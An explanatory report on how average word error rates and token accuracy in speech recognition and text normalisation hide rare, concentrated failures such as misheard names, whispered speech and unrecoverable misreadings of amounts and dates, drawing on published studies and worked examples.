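# Reporting the reliability of speech and language systems when average error hides rare, concentrated failures

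## What an average error rate measures and what it leaves out

Speech recognition systems convert spoken language into text. Speech synthesisers read text aloud, machine translation systems translate between languages, and AI note-takers write up conversations such as medical consultations. Nearly all of these systems today learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Nobody can tell how well such a system will perform by inspecting it, so developers run it on test data, compare its output with the correct answers and publish the share of errors, usually as one average.

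In speech recognition, that average is usually the word error rate (WER). *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of how recognisers treat different speakers, puts WER's share of use at 86.56% in three years of papers at Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech technology. A low WER can hide concentrated failures, which are errors that fall mostly on a small, identifiable part of the inputs, such as surnames, one dialect or whispered speech, because a small part of the inputs has little effect on the average.

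### How WER works

Suppose a user dictates "please do not call Maria before noon" and the recogniser writes "please do call Mario before the noon". A scoring program lines the two up word by word.

| Correct text | please | do | not | call | Maria | before | (none) | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | please | do | (none) | call | Mario | before | the | noon |
| Error | | | deletion | | substitution | | insertion | |

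Among all possible alignments the program takes one that needs the fewest edits. As von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, define it, WER is that minimum number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), divided by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) here is (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 43%. Inserted words increase the numerator but not the denominator, so WER can exceed 100%.

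The split into three kinds of error is less reliable than the total. A poster by Huang, Patel and colleagues for *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* gives the example of a system that turns "worked to straighten out" into "worked street out". One alignment pairs "street" with "to" and counts "straighten" as missing. Another pairs "street" with "straighten" and counts "to" as missing. Both give two errors, but the missing word differs, which matters to anyone who wants to know which words go wrong.

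WER also depends on the judge, meaning the person, program or reference text used to decide whether an output is an error. A second paper titled *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) uses two correct texts for the same 106 English dictations: the script the speaker meant to send, and a record of what the speaker actually said, including slips and repeats. The two texts differ by 4.2% of the words, about as much as the whole WER of a good system. On recordings from a quiet room, Google's Gemini scored 6.9% against the script in its default setting and 3.9% in a mode that removes repeats. Against the spoken record, the order reversed, with 3.7% for the default setting and 4.6% for the other mode, though this difference is within chance. Human transcribers do not reach zero either. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a set of slides from the US standards agency, reports a WER of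 10.3% for the human-made closed captions of one test collection.

### Averages over words, utterances and speakers

*Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) sets out two ways to average error rates. For n utterances, where utterance i has e_i errors and N_i reference words, the average over words is Σe_i / ΣN_i, and the average over utterances is (1/n) Σ(e_i / N_i). The first weights all words equally, and the second weights all utterances equally. A third option is to compute a rate for each speaker and average those rates.

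Suppose one speaker dictates three messages of 30 words each and the recogniser makes no mistakes, while another dictates a single ten-word message and the recogniser gets five words wrong. The error rate is 5% averaged over words (5 errors in 100), 12.5% averaged over utterances (the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 50%), and 25% averaged over speakers (the mean of 0 and 50%). All three figures are correct, but a supplier who quotes only the first is using the average that gives the least weight to the person the system fails. People who get poor results from voice input may well use it less, which would reduce their weight in the average over words even further.

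### The total as a weighted sum

A stratum is a part of the test data that the evaluator scores separately, such as names or noisy calls. If stratum i makes up a share p_i of the words and has error rate e_i, the overall rate is

overall WER = p_1 × e_1 + p_2 × e_2 + … = Σ p_i × e_i

(The sum is exact provided that the scorer assigns each inserted word to some stratum, for instance that of the neighbouring word.)

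Suppose names make up 2% of words and have an error rate of 40%, while all other words have an error rate of 3%. Names then contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall word error rate (WER) and other words contribute 2.94, for a total of 3.74%. If a new version gets 50% of names wrong but only 2% of other words, the contributions are 1.0 and 1.96. The WER falls by about a fifth, to 2.96%, even though the system has become worse at names. With these shares, a one-point improvement on other words offsets a 49-point deterioration on names. A system that got every name wrong would still have a WER below 5% if its error rate on other words stayed at 3%.

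In real systems, a lower average error rate can come with a higher error rate on rare words. *TARQ* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for compressing speech recognisers to fit on smaller devices, and scored rare words (those that occur less than once per million words of English) separately. For one small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, the compression method GPTQ gave a mean WER of 9.48% over six test sets, and OmniQuant gave 10.52%. On rare words, GPTQ did worse, with 47.57% against 45.27% for OmniQuant. A buyer who compared only the mean WERs would have picked GPTQ, despite its higher error rate on rare words.

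Errors on names add little to WER when names are a small share of the words. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, names were 183 of 10,776 words. Deepgram, the recogniser with the largest gap, wrote 81.4% of name words correctly against 91.1% of other words, and that 9.7-point gap adds only about 0.2 points to its WER. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which covers recognisers for three Kenyan languages, warns that a system can also improve its total WER and remain unreliable for one speaker group or recording condition.

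### Scattered errors and lost messages

Errors can also be concentrated in particular messages, whatever words those contain. If a recogniser gets 300 words wrong across 1,000 messages of ten words each, its WER is 3%, whether it makes one error in each of 300 messages or loses 30 messages entirely and transcribes the other 970 perfectly. Averaging over utterances also gives 3% in both cases, because the messages are equally long. Counting the messages that contain any error makes losing 30 entire messages look ten times better than making single errors in 300, at 3% against 30%.

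Which case is worse depends on how the system is used. Readers can usually correct one wrong word in ten from context, but they can't reconstruct a message that is completely lost. If that message was a call for help, getting 970 others exactly right doesn't make up for losing it.

### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar inputs

Older recognisers chose every word from a fixed list and could never write a word that was not on it, which was called an out-of-vocabulary word. Most current recognisers build words from pieces, such as syllables or single letters, and can in principle write anything, so "out-of-vocabulary" now also refers to words that are absent from the training data or very rare in it.

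A recogniser that can spell a rare word may still not output it. It writes piece by piece, at each step favouring the piece that best fits both the sound and the patterns it learned in training. The training data contains thousands of examples of a common word but few or none of a rare surname, so the recogniser often outputs a familiar word that sounds similar. Wang and colleagues give the example of "bartley" transcribed as "partly". The training objective adds to the problem, because training usually minimises the average loss (the penalty for errors), and rare words count in that average only as often as they occur.

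A low average error rate can hide a much higher error rate on rare words. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) tests a recogniser that builds words from pieces. Its total word error rate (WER) is 4.4%, but it gets 58.8% of rare words wrong. "Rare" here means the least frequent words that together make up 1% of running text.

In *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, presented at Interspeech, Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied three speech recognisers and one brain-to-text system, which decodes attempted speech from the neural activity of a person who cannot speak. They refined the alignment so that each error was matched to the right word, then sorted the errors by word frequency. In every model, error rates differed markedly between frequent, infrequent and rare words. Newer architectures and pre-training on unlabelled speech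 lowered error rates but left a substantial gap between frequent and infrequent words. The brain-to-text system also had the gap, even though its word error rate was only 4.2%. On their poster, they note that building words from pieces still gives uneven accuracy, and they suspect this is because some words occur more often than others.

They also measured how much each error changed the meaning, and errors on infrequent words changed it more. A language model, not human readers, produced that measure, so it is weaker evidence than the error counts. The finding is still plausible, because common words are often ones like "the" and "of", while a rare word may be the name of a drug or a street.

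Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, give enough detail to break a real total into its parts. They ran recognisers on human recordings of 500 audiobook sentences and counted the words each recogniser missed. The table below gives their figures for a recogniser named OWSM v3.1, with shares and contributions added.

| How often the word occurs in English | Words in the test | Share of words | Missed | Contribution to the total |
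|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare (under about once in 3 million words) | 380 | 3.6% | 32.9% | 1.2 points |
| Rare | 783 | 7.5% | 8.9% | 0.7 points |
| Middling | 1,319 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 0.6 points |
| Common (at least about once in 32,000 words) | 7,930 | 76.2% | 1.5% | 1.1 points |
| All | 10,412 | 100% | 3.6% | 3.6 points |

The overall miss rate of 3.6% describes none of the four rows well. Very rare words make up one word in 28 but a third of the misses. Bad audio explains only part of this, because at least one of two other recognisers, given the same recordings, got 54% of the words that OWSM missed. The team chose 200 of the sentences for their many rare words, so on ordinary text the overall miss rate would be lower and rare words would contribute even less to it.

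An input can also be unfamiliar in its sound. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training or test data hardly contain. Whispering is an example, since a whisper lacks the vocal cord vibration of normal speech. Mansoor and colleagues compared two commercial systems, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, and found a large difference on whispers that a test on normal speech would not reveal. Their word error rates (WER) were 7.4% and 7.3% on normal speech in a quiet room, and 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered messages. That comparison used only 16 clips from one reader, but the result held up on a public collection of 107 speakers who read the same passage aloud and in a whisper. Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% to 25.0%, and GPT-Live's from 1.3% to 2.1%. Zoom's whispered WER was 20% or more for 45 of the 107 speakers, while GPT-Live's was below 20% for all of them.

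Some people's ordinary speech is out-of-distribution. Dysarthria is a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, caused for example by cerebral palsy or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on eight speakers with dysarthria. The leading services had a word error rate of around 1 to 2% for mild cases, but every service was above 51% for severe cases. About 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria. If they used a service as much as everyone else and it got half their words wrong, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its average error rate over the whole population.

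### What the average is good for

The average has advantages for comparing systems. Von Neumann and colleagues ask that a measure used for ranking be "unfoolable", meaning that there should be no obvious way to improve the number without improving the system. The example with the names shows that overall WER does not fully meet this standard, but a score on names alone would be easier to fool, because a recogniser could do well on it by writing names everywhere, which overall WER penalises. Overall WER also takes little computation, and two laboratories that share a test set and a scoring program will get the same number. Measures of meaning require a trained language model, and their values are comparable only if everybody uses the same one.

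The average is also the most precise figure a test gives, because it uses all the data. In the dictation test, GPT-Live's 7.3% on quiet English has a 95% confidence interval of 6.3 to 8.3%. Deepgram's gap on names, which is based on 183 words, has an interval of 3.3 to 16.7 points. The average will therefore often show clearly whether this year's version beats last year's, even when the figures for individual strata are too imprecise to do so.

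Average word error rate (WER) is a fair estimate of correction work if each error takes about the same effort to fix and the user notices them all. At 3% WER, a 10,000-word text needs about 300 corrections, however the errors are distributed. But users can miss errors when a recogniser drops the end of a message, because nothing on the screen marks the gap. WER also tracks meaning fairly well in aggregate. Alsayegh and Masood found two measures of preserved meaning largely redundant with it at that level, with exceptions among the transcripts that had many errors.

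In *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2021) survey the goals that developers set for machine learning. They grant that average performance is intuitive, convenient in theory and easy to implement, but object that a good average guarantees nothing about under-represented groups, rare catastrophic events or data that differ from the training data.

### Severity, operational profile and certification

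Severity is how much harm or misunderstanding an error causes, not how many words it affects. In the message about Maria, the extra "the" is harmless, "Mario" may send the call to the wrong person, and the missing "not" reverses the request, yet each counts as one error. Some evaluators grade severity. In *mu-bench* (2026), a test of commercial recognisers in several languages, a language model rates each utterance as having a significant error (one that changes the meaning or misspells a form entry), a minor error (some words differ but the meaning stands) or none.

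The operational profile is the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. These probabilities are the weights p_i that matter to a user, and they may be quite different from the test set's weights. The recogniser from the worked example, with 40% error on names and 3% elsewhere, would have a WER of 6.7% instead of 3.74% in a telephone directory service where names are 10% of words. *A Dataset for Evaluating ASR on Specialized Vocabulary* points out that standard test sets consist mainly of common words, so they usually understate the error rate in actual use.

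In certification, an authority formally decides that a system meets a stated requirement and may be used. If the requirement is "at most 3% WER", the recogniser that makes one small error in each of 300 messages and the one that loses 30 whole messages both pass. To distinguish them, the requirement must specify the strata, the severity of error that counts as a failure and the operational profile. The authority then needs an upper confidence bound (the highest failure rate that the test results do not rule out) for each stratum, where data are scarcest.

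## Text normalisation: over 99% accurate, with misread amounts and dates

Before a speech synthesiser can read "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall and weighs 150lb" aloud, a program has to turn "6ft" into "six feet" and "150lb" into "one hundred fifty pounds". This step, text normalisation, covers numbers, dates, times, amounts of money, measurements and abbreviations. The right reading often depends on context. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, give the example of the number 123, which takes the word "hundred" when it counts pages but becomes "one twenty three" when it is a house number.

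Engineers have traditionally written text normalisation rules by hand for each language, which takes a lot of expert labour. Systems that learn the task from examples would save most of that work, and they have been very good for a decade by the usual measure, the share of words handled correctly. That measure is misleading because most words need no normalisation. Pramanik and Hussain (2018), in *Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks*, found that 92.5% of the words in a large English data set stay as they are. A program that changed nothing would therefore be 92.5% accurate on that data set, even though it couldn't read any numbers.

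### The 2016 experiment at Google

Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, tested whether recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, could learn the whole task. Training data were scarce because people don't normally write out text such as "150lb" in words. Sproat and Jaitly therefore ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia text and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel, Google's existing normaliser, which consists mostly of hand-written rules. They treated Kestrel's output as the correct answer in both training and testing, so the scores measure agreement with Kestrel. A manual check of about 1,000 examples put Kestrel's error rate at roughly 0.1% in English and 2.1% in Russian.

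Sproat and Jaitly tried two designs. The split design uses two networks. One reads a token (a word, number or punctuation mark) character by character and proposes readings without using the context, and the other, a language model, picks the reading that best fits the sentence. The second design is a single network that receives the token with three words on either side. Its attention mechanism lets it focus on the relevant characters as it writes each word. In early runs the single network left too many tokens unchanged because unchanged tokens dominated the training data, so they kept only about one in ten of the unchanged ones.

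The English test set had about 92,000 tokens from a part of the data not used to train either design. The counts below are for the single network and differ slightly for the split design.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Accuracy, split design | Accuracy, single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92,416 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Ordinary words | 68,029 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Punctuation | 17,726 | 100% | 100% |
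| Dates | 2,808 | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Whole numbers | 1,067 | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| Measurements | 142 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| Digits read one by one | 37 | 24.3% | 86.5% |
| Money | 36 | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| Fractions | 13 | 56.2% | 92.3% |
| Times | 8 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Ordinary words and punctuation make up 93% of the tokens. The accuracies by class imply that the split design gets about 5.5% of the remaining 6,700 or so tokens wrong, compared with 0.7% of all tokens. For the single network, the figures are about 1.3% and 0.3%.

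The test was also much too small to measure the error rate on amounts of money precisely. The single network got one of 36 wrong, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 12.5%, or one in eight.

### Errors that a listener cannot undo

Some of the errors were harmless differences of form. Others were not:

| Written | Correct reading | Network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| £900 million | nine hundred million pounds | nine hundred million euros |
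| 60 | sixty | six |
| 11/10/2008 | 10 November 2008, in words | 10 October 2008, in words |
| 2 mA | two milliamperes | two million liters |
| 18:00:00Z | eighteen hours zero minutes and zero seconds z | eighteen hundred cubic minutes |

The pounds and sixty errors come from the split design, and the other three come from the single network. That network reads 99.9% of dates correctly, and the misread month is one of its few date errors.

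Sproat and Jaitly attribute the wrong units to the way neural networks learn from context. A network learns that "pounds" and "euros" are related because both follow amounts. This is useful in many tasks, but a synthesiser has to read the currency on the page. In the split design, the correct reading was among the proposals for 99.8% of tokens, so in most of the errors the language model chose a wrong reading when the correct one was available. If the proposals include both "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms", the rest of the sentence may not show which is right.

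Zhang, Sproat and colleagues call such cases unrecoverable errors. If a synthesiser reads "the road is 45 km long" as "forty five kilometer long", the grammar is wrong but the listener still understands the distance. If it reads "thirty five kilometers long", the sentence is fluent but the distance is false, and the listener cannot infer the original. Accuracy counts each of these as one error, even when it is reported by class.

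Sproat (2022), in *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, argues that the rarity of these errors makes things worse, because nobody can ever be sure that the system will not completely misread the next number. That overstates the problem a little, since a rare error does less total harm than a frequent one. He is right about the practical difficulty, though, because users learn to check when errors are frequent but don't know which amounts to check when errors are rare and sound perfectly normal.

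### Test tokens that also occurred in training

Sproat and Jaitly kept the test text separate from the training text, but 99.5% of the English test tokens (98.9% of the Russian) also occurred in the training data. They worried that the networks might be memorising, so they scored the 475 English tokens that were not in the training data.

The split design read 82.9% of the new tokens correctly and 99.5% of the familiar ones. The single network read 90.6% and 99.8% correctly. Both got some complicated new expressions right, such as "13.1549 km²", so neither was only memorising. But new tokens, which made up about half a percent of the total, produced more than 15% of the single network's errors.

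The headline accuracy is therefore evidence mainly about strings whose readings the network had already seen. It is a reasonable guide for synthesising more Wikipedia text, because the next articles will overlap with the training data in the same way, but it is weak evidence for bank letters or parts catalogues. If 5% of the tokens in such a text were new, the same two error rates would more than double the overall error rate. New tokens are also likely to be concentrated in amounts and similar strings, because ordinary words recur often, whereas £1,347.62 may occur only once.

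Sproat and Jaitly also trained the single network on a smaller set of 11.4 million tokens, about as much as a small team could label by hand. They tested it on 1,000 sentences with amounts and measurements that were absent from the training data. It read 95.5% of the 471 money expressions correctly, misreading about one in 22, but its accuracy over all tokens in those sentences was 99.5%.

### How a grammar restricts the network

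Their remedy was a filter that limits what the network can write. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues later extended it to dates and other expressions under the name "covering grammar". The 2016 version works as follows:

1. Engineers write a small grammar for money and measurements. It has about 150 lines and a list of some 450 currency and measurement expressions. An algorithm learns the number names from a few hundred examples.
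2. When a token arrives, the program compares it with the grammar. If the grammar does not cover the token, the network works alone.
3. If the grammar covers it, the program generates every permissible reading. For "200kg" these are "two hundred kilogram" and "two hundred kilograms". The grammar is deliberately loose and leaves the choice between singular and plural to the network.
4. The network writes one word at a time. After "two hundred", both "kilogram" and "kilograms" are open to it, but "milligram" carries an infinite cost.
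5. A large bonus for completing a listed reading keeps the network from stopping early at "two hundred".

On 1,000 sentences rich in amounts, the filter raised accuracy on measurements from 97.9% to 99.1%, cutting errors from 21 to about 9, and on money from 96.5% to 97.1%. The network alone read "£5" as "five", but with the filter it read "five pounds". Accuracy over all tokens was 99.7% with or without the filter, so the average did not show these improvements.

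The filter's main benefit is that it restricts the kinds of error the system can make. This restriction applies to every token the grammar covers, including amounts nobody has tested, whereas an accuracy figure from a test applies to other inputs only as far as they resemble the test set. For "200kg", the worst remaining outcome is "two hundred kilogram", because the grammar does not allow "two hundred milligrams". An engineer can check this by reading the grammar, without running a test.

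The guarantee holds only if the grammar matches the input and the program enforces the list, and the 2016 filter did not fully meet these conditions. Its grammar did not match "7000 hg" (hectograms) or "600 billion kWh". The filter brought no improvement on the money expressions absent from training, mostly because it did not recognise the ones that the network got wrong. In three cases with Indian rupees, such as "Rs.149", the grammar matched but the output was still wrong, probably because none of the network's candidates was a permissible reading. Sproat and Jaitly thought the only solution in such cases was probably to override the network.

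*Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022) describes a similar hybrid, in which a grammar lists all readings of an ambiguous token such as "1/4" and a language model picks one. The model can't output a number outside that list, but it can still choose "one fourth" where the writer meant a date.

In Russian, the filter lowered the accuracy score on measurements from 87.7% to 85.6% because the reference readings, which came from Kestrel, were faulty. Sproat and Jaitly examined the 50 cases that had apparently deteriorated. In 34 of them, Kestrel had wrongly rendered a valid measurement as silence. In nearly all the others, Kestrel had corrected the writer's grammar, while the filtered network had read what was written. The filter also produced 67 clear improvements, such as "ten kilonewtons" where the network alone had produced "ten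 kiloliters".

### Better networks and the 2022 challenge

Later networks made fewer of these errors but did not eliminate them. Pramanik and Hussain gave their network an external memory and reached 99.4% overall accuracy, slightly below the 2016 result. By their own analysis of the errors, it was better on dates, where it made no unacceptable mistakes. Its remaining unacceptable errors involved units and numbers that were rare in the training data. It read "88.5 million HRK" (Croatian kunas) as yen and 14,356,007 as about 1.4 million. When they repeated the rare units in training until each occurred 100 times, all the unacceptable errors on measurements in their English test disappeared. Doing the same for large numbers only reduced the count from three to two. Repetition can cover a finite list of units, but no training set can cover all numbers.

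In *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Ro, Stahlberg and colleagues at Google (2022) used BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. Their best system made an error in 1.42% of sentences and still read "⅞ inch" as "five eighth". They concluded that new architectures, pre-training or more labelled data would not completely solve the problem.

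Sproat issued a public challenge to build a normaliser for a reasonably complex language, such as Russian, using only neural methods and eliminating unrecoverable errors. He expected that someone would eventually succeed, but he objected to the assumption that such "boring" problems would be solved automatically once the exciting ones were.

### The 2023 reply

Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), in *A Chat About Boring Problems*, argued that unrecoverable errors are already very rare, and that crude scoring had made neural systems look worse than they are. A scoring program counts any departure from the reference as an error, even when both readings are acceptable, as when a US telephone number is read digit by digit instead of in pairs. They therefore sorted the departures by hand into categories that included awkward format, paraphrase, unwanted correction of the source text, and stray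 additions such as "Sure, I can do that".

They gave GPT-4 a few dozen example sentences, had it normalise each test sentence 20 times, and took the most common answer. The test set was 7,551 sentences from the data that Sproat and Jaitly released. GPT-4's output differed from Kestrel's in 540 of them, which they examined by hand.

| | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after manual review | 108 | 174 |
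| of which format only, original still recoverable | 64 | 143 |
| Unrecoverable errors | 9 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 97.7% |

The case for finer labels is convincing. Four fifths of GPT-4's apparent errors were not errors, and Kestrel's hand-written rules made one unrecoverable error, reading "9/11" as "nine elevenths", where GPT-4 was correct.

However, the reply does not meet Sproat's request to eliminate unrecoverable errors. GPT-4 made nine of them, while the rule-based system, Kestrel, made one. If the two were equally prone to such errors, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. In a service that reads a million such sentences a day, GPT-4 would corrupt the meaning of roughly 1,200, compared with about 130 for Kestrel. GPT-4 is more accurate on average but makes more of the errors that matter most, which is the pattern Sproat had complained about.

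Zhang, Bartley and colleagues object that some of the nine were mild. "In 1893-94" became "in eighteen ninety three ninety fourths", from which a listener can probably work out the years. They count only three as egregious, including a catalogue number, 004913, that was read as "four zero four nine one three". That narrows the gap but does not close it, and they counted only errors in English strings. They also did not inspect sentences in which GPT-4 and Kestrel agreed, so the table omits any error that both made. To address the remaining errors, they propose constraining the output, which they think could eliminate unrecoverable errors. This is close to the hybrid that Sproat and Jaitly recommended in 2016.

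### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models now have a lower average error than rule-based normalisers in several tests. *PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Siri's rule-based normaliser on 540 difficult examples in each of eight languages. GPT-4o had the lower word error rate (WER) in every language, with 4.28% in American English compared with 9.84% for Siri's rules. Wong and colleagues note that Siri's rules predate the benchmark and were not tuned to it.

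Some categories did not follow those averages. In Mexican Spanish, GPT-4o had a lower overall WER than the rules (7.69% against 11.92%), but its WER on sports scores was 11.61%, while the rules made no errors, and on currencies both had a WER of 13.95%. These category figures are rough because there were only 20 examples per category. WER is also a poor guide to how serious the errors are. The benchmark accepts "may twentieth twenty twenty three" for 05/20/2023, so a correct reading such as "the twentieth of may two thousand and twenty three" would count as six word errors, while a wrong year such as "twenty twenty four" would count as one. Wong and colleagues do not report how many errors were unrecoverable.

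Rule-based normalisers also produce nonsense. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) records one that split "$1,890.125375" in two, reading the first part as "one thousand eight hundred and ninety point one dollars" and the remaining digits as a separate number, 25,375. For the reverse task, which turns a recogniser's spoken-form words back into figures, *Towards Efficient Simultaneous Inverse Text Normalization with Pretrained Text-to-Text Language Model* (2026) reports WERs of 4.18% and 0.64% for a neural model in two tests. A hybrid with hand-written rules had about twice the neural model's error rate in one test and more than six times in the other. But these rates are averages, and *Dynamic Context-Aware Streaming Pretrained Language Model For Inverse Text Normalization* (2025) names unrecoverable errors as the most significant drawback of purely neural systems for this task.

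Some newer tests score only the expression that needs converting, so ordinary words do not inflate the result. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026) does this for Chinese news, where a match score read as a range means something different. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's speech synthesiser, does the same with hard cases such as "$4.8M", "V3.2.1" and equations. Alibaba's own system was the best in that comparison, with 65.7% right in English and 68.7% in Chinese, according to a language model that judged transcripts of the audio. The items are much harder than Wikipedia's, so these scores do not mean that synthesisers have got worse since 2016.

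The strongest evidence for the neural side now comes from Sproat himself. To avoid overlap between training and test data, Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six number systems that no model can have seen. One puts units before tens, as German does, and another reverses the order of "two thousand" but not of "one thousand", as Igbo does. Each model received about 50 examples, then had to name 500 new numbers below one million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, differed from the reference in only two of the six systems. Li and Sproat traced the differences to a bug in their reference grammar and a few examples they had accidentally left out. They consider the model's answers more natural and call the problem of number names solved "within the bounds of what the above experiments test".

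Li and Sproat tested only number names, not dates, currencies or abbreviations, so the experiment does not show whether a system would ever read "£900 million" as euros. Even with no errors in 500 numbers, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.6%, or about one number in 170. Li and Sproat add that the 2023 reply did not eliminate unrecoverable errors, and that in their experience neural models still occasionally misread a number for no obvious reason.

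Opus 4.8 is also far larger than the models that developers put inside speech synthesisers, where a reply has to start within a fraction of a second. The normaliser in *TontaubeV1* (2026) is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers warn that it "can normalize incorrectly or alter wording". They advise users who need exact control to bypass it and supply the spoken form themselves. For comparison, the hand-written Khmer grammar in *THA* (2026) normalises a typical sentence in 3.4 milliseconds on one laptop core, and its remaining errors come mostly from spellings it does not cover. One very large model has met Sproat's challenge for number names, but none of these studies shows a purely neural system that performs full text normalisation without unrecoverable errors.

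## Speech recognition of names and specialised vocabulary

A speech recogniser has to transcribe surnames, street names, company names and technical terms that hardly occur in its training data. People keep inventing new ones, so a short grammar cannot cover them all, whereas it can cover every reading of "200kg" because there are only so many units of measurement.

In some uses the name is also the only word that matters. If a caller tells a taxi line "I'm on Alemany" and the transcript reads "I'm on Germany", two of the three words are right, but the transcript is useless for sending a taxi. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recognisers get such names wrong.

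### Street names in San Francisco

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on recordings of San Francisco street names, and the models got the street wrong 44% of the time on average. The 2,262 recordings came from 78 people in the United States, who each said "I'm on" followed by each of 29 names, such as Geary, Junipero Serra, Cesar Chavez and O'Shaughnessy. Some speakers had only English as their primary language, some had English and another language, and some had only a language other than English. The researchers accepted misspellings that sound the same as the real names, such as "Caesar Chavez" and "Servantes" (for Cervantes).

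Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the study, gives the average as 39%, also for 15 models, and does not explain why this differs from the study's figure. It also reports that Whisper-Large, the biggest version of Whisper, has a word error rate (WER) of 14% on general speech but gets 27% of the street names wrong.

Across the models, 46% of street names were transcribed correctly when spoken by people whose primary language is not English, compared with 64% when spoken by people who speak only English. Accent therefore explains only part of the problem, since the models also failed on more than a third of the names spoken by the English-only group.

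To estimate the consequences, Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcribed names on Google Maps and measured how far each result was from the street the speaker meant. They did this only for Whisper-Base, one of the smallest versions of Whisper. The average distance was 1.26 miles for English-only speakers and 2.40 miles for people whose primary language is not English.

The averages leave out transcripts that the map service could not place. Those failures may be less harmful, because a booking system that can't find a street can ask the caller to repeat it, but if the transcript names the wrong street and that street exists, the system sends the car there. Distance is also a rough measure for streets, since a long street has no single location.

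The team estimated the cost of an error at about $4 in fares and time, and the total for San Francisco's taxis at about $2.1 million a year. They call the estimate a lower bound because it assumes that all riders are primarily English speakers. It could still be too high, because a booking system may read the street back to the caller or already have the phone's location.

The data include too few speakers to establish the exact size of the difference between language groups. The public version contains 47 of the original speakers and 45 new ones, but of these 92, just 12 speak only English and 14 have a primary language other than English. Each person contributes 29 recordings, which provide much more information about that person's voice than about the group.

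### Training on synthetic pronunciations

Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with artificial speech. They first tried cloning accented voices and having the clones say the street names. This failed because XTTS, the open speech synthesiser they used, replaced the accents with American or British ones. For example, a clone of a German speaker sounded like the same person with an American accent.

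To get around this, the researchers had XTTS read sentences in another language that contained the English name. For "Estoy en Washington", the synthesiser applied Spanish pronunciation to the whole sentence, including "Washington". A program then extracted the audio of the name, and the researchers checked each clip by hand. They repeated this in 16 languages and used fewer than 1,000 clips to train Whisper-Base further.

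On the real recordings, accuracy rose by 116% relative to the original model for people whose primary language is not English, and by 60% for multilingual speakers. The paper's abstract reports "nearly 60%" for the first group. Relative gains look large when the starting point is low. Whisper-Base originally recognised about 40% of names correctly across all speakers, so a 60% gain would bring it to 64%, with more than a third of names still wrong.

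The training clips contained the same street names as the test. When the team trained on other street names, accuracy rose only from 40% to 46%, so most of the gain came from learning those particular names rather than from learning to understand accents in general. The speakers whom the original model had served worst improved more. Some of that difference is expected by chance, because a speaker who scored unusually badly on 29 recordings will tend to score closer to the average with any other model.

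A city can download its full list of streets and train a speech recogniser on all of them, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. This works because the list changes slowly, but it is much less practical for the names of future callers.

### Why the common word wins

Rare words have few training examples, so recognisers tend to write a common word that sounds similar. The effect of frequency is easiest to see in the formula that older recognisers used explicitly:

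P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the words fit the sound. The second is how likely the words are regardless of the sound, which a language model estimates from text. Current recognisers usually learn both in one network, but frequent words still have a similar advantage.

*The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, a column in the magazine *Speech Technology*, gives an example from dictation in which "Ainu", the name of an indigenous people of northern Japan, was transcribed as "I knew". Suppose "I knew" is 1,000 times as common in the training text. The recogniser will then write "Ainu" only if the sound fits it more than 1,000 times as well, or if the surrounding words make "Ainu" likely enough to offset the difference. Because the two sound almost the same, the recogniser has to rely on the surrounding words, and a recording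 that consists of "I'm on" and a street name has hardly any.

Unfamiliar names are also harder to recognise because they may have several plausible spellings, such as Alemany, Almany and Alamany, while a common word normally has one. A recogniser looks for the single most probable text. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the speaker having said the name, divided equally among three spellings, and 40% to a common word that sounds similar. Each spelling has only 20%, so the recogniser chooses the common word even though it gave the name a higher total probability.

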